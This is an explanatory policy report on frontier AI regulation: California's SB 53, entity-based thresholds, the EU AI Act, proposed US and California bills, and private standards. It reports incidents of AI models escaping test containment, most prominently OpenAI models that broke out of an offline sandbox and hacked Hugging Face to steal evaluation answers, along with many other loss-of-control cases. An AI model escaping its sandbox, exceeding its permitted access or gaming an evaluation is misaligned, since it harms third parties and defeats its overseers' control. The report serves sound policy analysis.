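All three states use a combination of how much computation went into a model and how much money its developer makes to decide when their laws apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for dropping the test based on a model's computation and applying frontier rules according to a company's overall characteristics, such as its yearly spending on computation or on AI research and development. They say American law already works this way in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

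They reject rules based on how people use AI because the compliance costs fall on users and discourage them from adopting it, which also burdens developers. They reject rules based on models because they consider computation a poor measure of danger. Shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when it reasoned for longer before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047's threshold would almost certainly not have covered it. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover more and more models that are far from the frontier.

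Computation is also becoming hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate training data, or a failed run that a company had to restart. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a successor with computation below the threshold. The law could cover the successor because of its origins, but that would require determining how much of the discovery came from the model and how much from human researchers. States might answer such questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

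A law might instead refer directly to dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that experts still disagree about how to measure these properties, which are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. One purpose of regulation is to find out whether these properties exist. A rule that applies to the whole company can also cover practices that aren't properties of any model, such as how the company guards secret algorithms or watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems.

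A company-wide rule can miss a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may call for further laws. A computation threshold could also miss such a company if it used an efficient method to stay below the threshold. For the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, a company-wide rule looks better suited to internal deployment, where one model helps to build the next and the boundaries between them become unclear. A spending test would also cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, which face lighter requirements under SB 53's revenue test.

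### The unreleased model under SB 53

Suppose a large developer finishes a model above the threshold in January and keeps it in house. It does not have to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't released the model. But its framework must still describe how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and what it does about models that might get around oversight.

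If the framework promises a safety review before any model can change code, and managers skip the review in early May, the company has broken the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework says only that the company takes "appropriate measures", the attorney general would struggle to show a breach. The company could also remove the promise in late April and publish the change in late May, weeks after the model got its new permissions.

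The state office would also receive the company's summaries. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that if a duty to report depends on an assessment with no minimum requirements, a company has reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring the company to follow a framework that addresses internal risk, but the company writes that framework itself.

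A developer can use one model to generate training data for its successor. If the successor is trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, it may not qualify as a frontier model under California's SB 53, however capable it is. The statute counts computation from the original training run and later modifications, but does not specifically address computation used to generate the training data.

A safety researcher who thought all this was dangerous could report it to the attorney general with legal protection. This protection may be the most useful provision in this case, because it is the only one that could give the state detailed information the company hadn't chosen to provide.

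### The first year

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore possibly the law, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so the group couldn't ask a court to settle the question.

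A much larger test followed in July, when OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been evaluating how well two of its models, one unreleased, could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found an unknown software flaw, escaped and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the evaluation. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

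This looks like the kind of event disclosure laws are meant to reveal, but according to Mission Local, a state official told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require at least a bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack might have met some of those conditions, but it was far from clear that it met all of them. Someone has to investigate an incident to know whether it qualifies, although the point of a report is to prompt that investigation.

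The public learned what happened because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the events, but the researchers agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services replied to criticism by saying the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

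Attorney General Rob Bonta eventually sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. These older laws let him seek penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders that would change how OpenAI works. OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

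According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, an investigation with a subpoena revealed about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had volunteered.

SB 53 still has supporters. In October the American Enterprise Institute still endorsed mandated transparency as the starting point. In November Ziosi and colleagues called the law a critical first step, though they want California to build up independent evaluation, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Their group has close ties to both the state and AI developers. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency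 Services, another has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 has been slow to produce evidence. The Office of Emergency Services' first report to the legislature on incidents is due on 1 January 2027. Johnson (2025) notes that the report will be anonymized, so the public won't learn which models were involved. It will also contain little if few events qualify as incidents.

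### Disclosure without a power to stop

Critics can fairly object that disclosure leaves the company in charge. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue for a penalty after a violation, but not for an order to prevent one. On the four questions about external checks, the law helps outsiders detect a company's decision, helps them a little to challenge it, and does almost nothing to help them stop or reverse it.

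Defenders of SB 53 see it as one stage in a process, in which evidence from disclosure persuades legislators to add stronger powers where they are needed. Events since July partly bear this out. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to toughen SB 53. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). But the evidence that prompted these moves came from a victim, a voluntary statement and a subpoena, not from SB 53.

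Wiener thinks SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, says it would have let the state start on mandatory audits and further precautions against loss of control. Nobody can know whether those measures would have caught a flaw that OpenAI had missed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it.

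The July attack is better evidence that SB 53 requires too little information than that disclosure cannot work. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, along with any unexpected event that reveals dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. They also want regular reports on unreleased models, an agency that can investigate and update the reporting rules, and more information shared with officials who can act on it. A company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and the details later, to reduce the burden of reporting.

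With such rules, California might have learned about OpenAI's escaping agents earlier. Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity in May. An agency with that information could have asked questions, warned other companies and alerted the attorney general, but it would still have needed OpenAI's agreement or a court order to halt the tests. Bonta filed his suit on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

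## Laws that let an authority stop or penalise a developer

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no official in California could order the company to halt its tests without first persuading a court. Many people now want laws that let a public authority give such an order itself, or impose a penalty large enough to change a company's decisions. Some want prior approval, also called licensing, under which a developer may not train, use or release a model until an authority permits it. The European Union already has a law that gives a regulator some of these powers. Legislators in Washington and Sacramento have proposed several more such laws since July.

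### Why supporters don't rely on promises

A developer that slows down alone takes the whole loss but gets only part of the benefit, since its rivals' models remain as dangerous as before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

The conduct of Amodei's own company, Anthropic, gives some idea of how strong the competitive pressure is. He proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model may help to build the next one, but Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Amodei notes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. One that waited 90 days alone could lose its entire lead, but if the law made all of them wait that long, the gaps between them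 would stay about the same.

Penalties can also come too late. Nobody can recall published weights, and a company that caused a large enough disaster couldn't pay for it. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (iFeng) reported in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026). Supporters of a power to stop developers want an authority to be able to prevent harm on that scale.

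They also argue that only a government can bind every competitor at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent Senate leaders a letter that September with a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. The letter asked Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards. The coalition also wanted independent experts to examine models before companies use them internally and before they release them.

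Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early version of this case in 2023. They pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly, and that a developer may struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to keep regulators informed, and a way to make companies comply. For compliance, they considered both a supervisor that could punish violations and a licence that a company would need in advance. They regarded self-regulation as a useful first step but not enough.

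OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful models at the time, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The federal government later turned against even state-level regulation of frontier AI. The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea of licensing.

### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

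Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- Risk assessments: a developer would assess a new frontier model each time it began training or internal use, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Testing: government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
- Embedded evaluators: outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, to check that its safety practices are adequate and work as described.
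- A speed limit: the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.
- Capability thresholds: a model that reached a certain level of ability could not go into training or use without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. He opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks AI has great benefits and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

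This goes well beyond what Anthropic sought a few weeks earlier. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

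Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators in September and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, objected in a CNBC interview reported by iFeng that a bank examiner can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, while the evaluators in Amodei's plan could only investigate and report. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that testers have no veto, though they can make a company confront a risk before it decides. The November proposal answers much of Hill's objection by giving the government a blocking power, which it could use in response to what evaluators find. Hill doesn't think bank supervision works perfectly, since supervisors have missed major failures and have often grown too close to the banks.

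Some people who want a slowdown think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, speaks for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. Lifland sees many huge problems with the blocking power but still supports it, because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work for everyone else.

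### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced abilities, could significantly affect the European market or the public, and could spread widely.

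The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. The Act's preamble includes computation used to generate training data in the total, which would make it harder for a company to stay under the threshold by using one model to write the data for the next. SB 53 does not specifically address computation used to generate training data.

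Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models and the equipment that runs them.

These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that describes one way to meet them. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

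Under that chapter, a signatory must examine at least four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company decides in advance what level of each risk it will accept, and may not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. It must usually bring in outside evaluators, and it must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can question the risk limits the company has set. The company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, whether or not anybody is hurt. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. European harmonised standards are meant to replace the Code eventually.

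Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model through a programming interface or by examining the source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the market. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. A company can contest a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

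The EU AI Act lets a provider put a model on the market without the AI Office's approval, so the Office may have to act against a product that millions of people already use. It can have a hosted model withdrawn, but it can't retrieve weights that users have downloaded. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but it did not propose changing the timetable for general-purpose models. By December 2026 the AI Office had held its new powers for only four months. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission's first formal case, against X, took about two years to result in a fine.

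### The American bills

Members of Congress had put forward three federal proposals by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act from July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

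California legislators introduced their own package on 7 December, the first day of the state's new session. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had doubted at the August hearing whether anyone was complying with SB 53, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The details of AB 1 and SB 27 in the table come from Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a commentary on the texts of the two bills.

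| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Who can stop or delay a model | Limits on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Yes, on growth in abilities or on the resources used, with required human oversight |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Federal government, by withholding approval | No direct limit |
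| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Federal government | No direct limit |
| AB 1 | State-assigned evaluators inside the company | California's Office of Emergency Services | No general limit, but self-improvement counts as a catastrophic risk |
| SB 27 | Independent verifiers of monthly computing reports | Office of Emergency Services, for internal use in AI research | Yes, on computing power for research, with a minimum share for reducing risk |

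The three federal proposals differ most in what happens if the regulator does nothing. MONITOR requires a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so an overworked regulator would delay the release, whereas under a law that allows release unless somebody objects, the model would go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this weakness in an earlier framework that required CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline, so the requirement's force would have depended on CAISI's staff and tools.

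When the regulator is slow, licensing can make developers and their customers wait months for a harmless product. It also gives officials more power over a company that has done nothing wrong. A power to block specific models interferes less with business, but it works only if the regulator finds the danger in time.

To make early detection likely, SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could still block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a November outline in which the sponsors also promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.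 The draft adds liability for harm to third parties caused by model actions the developer didn't intend.

There are only about five frontier developers, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks direct government testing could be faster than building a private industry of assessors. But Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier AI systems.

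FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. As Restrepo (2026) describes it in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, the version introduced in July applied above 10^26 operations. It required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, much as SB 53 does, and the very largest to hire federally licensed verifiers. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on LessWrong, called the seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress. The draft had one advantage over the state laws in that its definition of a critical safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, did not require actual harm. An escape like the one in July might therefore have been reportable, although the draft left out the states'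 category for models that deceive their developers.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had considered a draft that would combine a legal duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

AB 1 would build on SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as Europe's. Developers would have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the companies, as PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports, and the Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency. That office only receives reports under SB 53, and it would need technical staff to use the new power well.

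SB 27 would change a frontier developer's business much more. Each month, a developer would publish how it divides its computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The state could limit the share spent on frontier research, require a minimum share for safety, and delay the use of new models in automated AI research. Mowshowitz, who supports both bills, says he would have rejected SB 27 a year earlier because he feared the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improving AI may be so close that California has to take that risk.

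### The unreleased model under European and federal law

The hypothetical developer introduced earlier finishes a model in January and keeps it in house. From March the model can read the company's whole codebase, and from early May it can launch training runs. By July it is directing other AI systems and producing data to train its successor. Suppose the model took more than 10^25 operations to train and the company already sells other models in Europe.

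The AI Office's power over this model depends on whether the model fits the Act's definition. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the developer would argue that its model is one of these. The Commission could respond by citing the preamble, which says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The preamble exempts a company's purely internal processes only if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. By July the company is using the model to make data for a product it intends to sell, so the Commission's argument is stronger than it was in January. But a court might still side with the company, because a preamble guides how a law is read and doesn't create duties.

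If the developer is right, the AI Office has to wait until the company sells the model or its successor in Europe. If the Commission is right, the Office could demand documents in March, when the model gains access to the codebase. It could also ask the company to revoke the permissions granted in May, but the Act first requires an evaluation that gives serious grounds for concern about systemic risk. An evaluation that began in May might well run into July. The Office's strongest measure, taking a model off the European market, would not stop staff in California from using it.

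SAFE would fit the case much better. Government evaluators would test the model in January, before anyone used it for work, and would still be on site when its permissions changed. The law would need to say whether widening a model's permissions counts as a new deployment requiring a new test. If so, the company would need to pass tests in March and again in early May. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which might mean an engineer had to approve each training run. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, so it could forbid the arrangement the company reaches in July.

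But if the president signed SAFE in March 2027, most of it, including the evaluators and standards, would not take effect until September 2028, 18 months later. A model finished in January 2028 could go through every stage of the example before then. The Commerce Secretary would already have emergency powers to halt it, but would have no evaluators inside the company to explain why that might be necessary.

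### Rules for something hard to define

A ban on recursive self-improvement has to distinguish it from ordinary engineering. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, asks whether a company would break such a ban by using a coding agent to improve its training software, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Amodei sees the same difficulty and wants to draw a line somewhere between two extremes. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, and he would not stop that. At the other extreme, a model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor does the same.

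A law could instead regulate things that usually accompany self-improvement. Amodei's waiting period applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", whatever work the model does afterwards, so a regulator wouldn't have to decide which research counts as self-improvement. It would still have to decide how much better a model must be before the wait begins, and a developer could release a series of small upgrades internally and argue that none was significant. Lifland's estimates of the delay generously assume that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement.

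SB 27 would regulate computing power, which a verifier can measure more easily than AI ability. Setting the limit as a share of a company's total computing power would leave a loophole. If a company's computing power tripled in a year and its permitted research share were halved, it could still do one and a half times as much research computing as the year before. Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 could also lead to absolute limits, which the regulator could change over time. An OpenAI employee known as Roon is worried about proportional caps but supports other parts of the bill.

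Lifland prefers limits on the computing power used for research over Amodei's capability thresholds. A capability threshold requires officials to judge whether a company's safety measures have kept up with what its model can do, and experts don't have reliable ways to measure either. A computing limit avoids much of that judgement, but it treats careful and careless research alike.

Any law that lets an authority block a developer requires some judgement. Terms such as "unacceptable risk" and "serious and immediate danger" are open to argument, and a company facing a large loss will dispute them. Legislators have accepted similar terms elsewhere. Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show a regulator that a new medicine is safe. But drug regulators can now rely on established kinds of trial, which frontier AI still lacks. Lifland thinks disputed decisions are unavoidable given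 the current state of the science. Amodei's administrative process would give a company reasons it could challenge and leave a record for the public, but it wouldn't ensure that the decisions were correct.

Short delays attract less opposition than bans. Lorica calls them a reasonable compromise when they allow for safety testing. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model can help with internal research, because public use may never reveal the dangers of giving the model access to a company's training systems.

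### Whether the law can arrive in time

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of lawmakers to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that four years earlier models struggled to write one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading developers. Thomas Woodside, whose Secure AI Project sponsors both California bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses that this is uncertain.

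SAFE's 18 months are not unusual. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the AI Office's powers began a year after that. An agency needs time to hire people, consult and write rules that courts will uphold. California law can move faster. A bill signed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028 by default, and an urgency measure can take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house vote for it.

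The federal proposals will also lapse if they haven't passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised one.

Even rules that take effect quickly might delay AI development only briefly. Lifland's group modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days beginning in January 2027. In the model, it delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company maintained it throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland describes these estimates as highly uncertain. Two months could be enough to finish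 a safety evaluation or repair a known security flaw, but his group believes that making superintelligent AI safe would require a slowdown of many years.

Congress could shorten the wait for some parts of SAFE. Evaluators can work without a complete set of federal standards, since Anthropic has already given staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. If government evaluators started work when the emergency powers took effect, the Commerce Secretary would have people inside the companies who could advise when to use those powers.

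## Technical standards, outside auditors and industry self-policing

Evaluators can start work before a government has finished writing its rules, but they eventually need standards to measure companies against. Some legal scholars and policy analysts would leave much of this to private bodies, with engineers writing the standards, independent organisations checking that developers meet them, and the state supervising from a distance. The Trump administration has chosen a looser arrangement. Under an accord that six companies signed with the president in September 2026, each company hires its own auditor and faces no penalty for breaking the accord.

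### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards as the second-best way to govern AI. The best would be a regulator that was accountable to voters, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to run. They doubt that anyone can build one, because these qualities conflict. Democratic procedure takes time, detailed rules go out of date, and the people who know the technology best often have interests that differ from the public's. Rejecting standards because they fall short of this ideal would be an example of what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana fallacy. Mueller and Yoo prefer to compare standards with government regulation as it actually works.

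Standards bodies draw on people who work with the technology every day, whereas an agency has to recruit such people or learn from them second-hand. A committee can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature. Because standards are voluntary, rival ones can coexist until companies learn which works better. Standards also cross borders easily. California cannot regulate a developer that does all its business in Japan, but that developer can follow the same standard as a Californian one.

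Mueller and Yoo draw on the history of the internet, mobile networks and encryption, which all developed largely under private standards. But a phone maker has a strong reason to follow the standard for mobile networks, because a phone that doesn't follow it can't make calls. An AI developer can ignore a safety standard and still have a model that works just as well and may reach customers sooner. Mueller and Yoo accept that voluntary adoption could lead to a race to the bottom. They think well-designed standards bodies and government support can manage this risk, so even their case for private standards depends partly on what governments do.

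### How a committee writes a standard

Some standards describe a product, such as the USB-C plug, while management standards describe how an organisation should run itself. ISO/IEC 27001, for example, covers how a company protects its information. Both kinds are more specific than the many lists of AI principles, such as fairness and accountability. Mueller and Yoo think these lists give developers little guidance on what to do.

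The best-known international body is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies. One member proposes a project, and if enough others agree, a working group of experts writes a draft. The members comment, the group revises the text, and the members vote. A draft passes the main vote if two-thirds of the members taking part in the project support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Members nominate the experts, but employers usually pay for the experts' time, so a large company can send more people than a consumer group can.

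Some other standards bodies are consortia made up mostly of companies. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which has written many of the internet's core standards, has no formal membership and lets anyone join its mailing lists and meetings.

A new ISO standard usually takes about three years. The EU AI Act took only slightly longer from proposal to entry into force, and California passed SB 53 in less than a year. The claim that standards are faster than laws is more convincing for small revisions, and for informal bodies like the Internet Engineering Task Force, than for a new ISO standard.

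### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The simplest route is a contract. A bank can require its AI supplier to hold a certificate and can sue if the supplier lets it lapse. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that it is least effective when it is most needed. A developer facing a halt to years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to another country.

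Governments can set conditions as buyers. Rosenbacke and colleagues want legislatures to attach their questions about control to the budgets of military and intelligence programmes. This gives a government no leverage over a developer that doesn't need its business.

Insurers can charge more, or refuse cover, when a company doesn't meet a standard. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s to test electrical equipment. Those insurers could learn from many past fires, but nobody has comparable figures for catastrophes caused by frontier models, so an insurer would struggle to tell which standards reduce the risk.

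Courts can also give a standard legal force. In a negligence case, a judge or jury asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what reasonable care involves. Following common practice isn't always enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt sensible precautions. A developer that followed a weak standard for frontier AI might therefore still be found negligent.

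The European Union has the most formal route. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that spells out a legal duty in technical detail. The standard becomes "harmonised" once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following it complies with the duties it covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. A company may choose another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law. Many companies therefore treat harmonised standards as compulsory.

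### What the existing documents leave out

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international management standard for AI. An organisation that adopts it must set an AI policy, assign responsibility for it to named roles, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls. A private certifier can check the organisation and issue a certificate.

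The standard was written for organisations of every kind, including a hospital that buys a scheduling tool. Each organisation chooses which of its activities to cover and what level of risk to accept. The standard sets no limit on a model's abilities and does not specify how to contain a model during a test of its hacking skills. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. In 2026 it reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems from test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The certificate was never evidence that the company could contain its models, so these cases do not make it worthless.

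The American equivalent is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes later NIST guidance that extends the framework to generative AI. That guidance lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks and suggests ways to reduce them, but sets no level of danger at which a developer should stop.

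CAISI, the government's testing centre within NIST, works most directly on frontier models. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it produced guidelines on how leading developers can prevent people from misusing increasingly capable models. It also tests models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with developers. These tests measure how capable a model is, but there is no agreed pass mark, and CAISI has no power to fail a model.

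Europe's harmonised standards would carry more legal weight, but they are late. In 2023 the Commission asked for the first set by spring 2025. The delay was one of its reasons for proposing to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. The standards it asked for cover those uses, not the duties for general-purpose models. Frontier developers instead rely on the Code of Practice, which helps signatories show that they comply but doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards would.

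All these documents therefore lack an agreed statement of which abilities are too dangerous without safeguards and what safeguards each one requires. An auditor of a frontier developer would need such a statement most. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against common accounting rules, but without common rules for AI safety, an auditor must rely on the developer's own policies or on personal judgement.

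### Overseers with a government licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that several private bodies develop such rules and compete with one another. The government would authorise and supervise these bodies, and developers would decide whether to opt in. A private body would check that a developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) over customers' misuse of its models.

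Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to defraud a pensioner. The pensioner could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the developer had not joined the certification scheme, the pensioner could try to sue both. The public gives up some lawsuits in exchange for closer oversight. The protection would not cover claims under civil-rights or consumer-protection law. It also would not have helped OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer had misused anything.

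Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He doesn't claim to know which method of oversight is best. Overseers could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a UN scientific panel on AI lists a similar idea, "regulatory markets", among its options.

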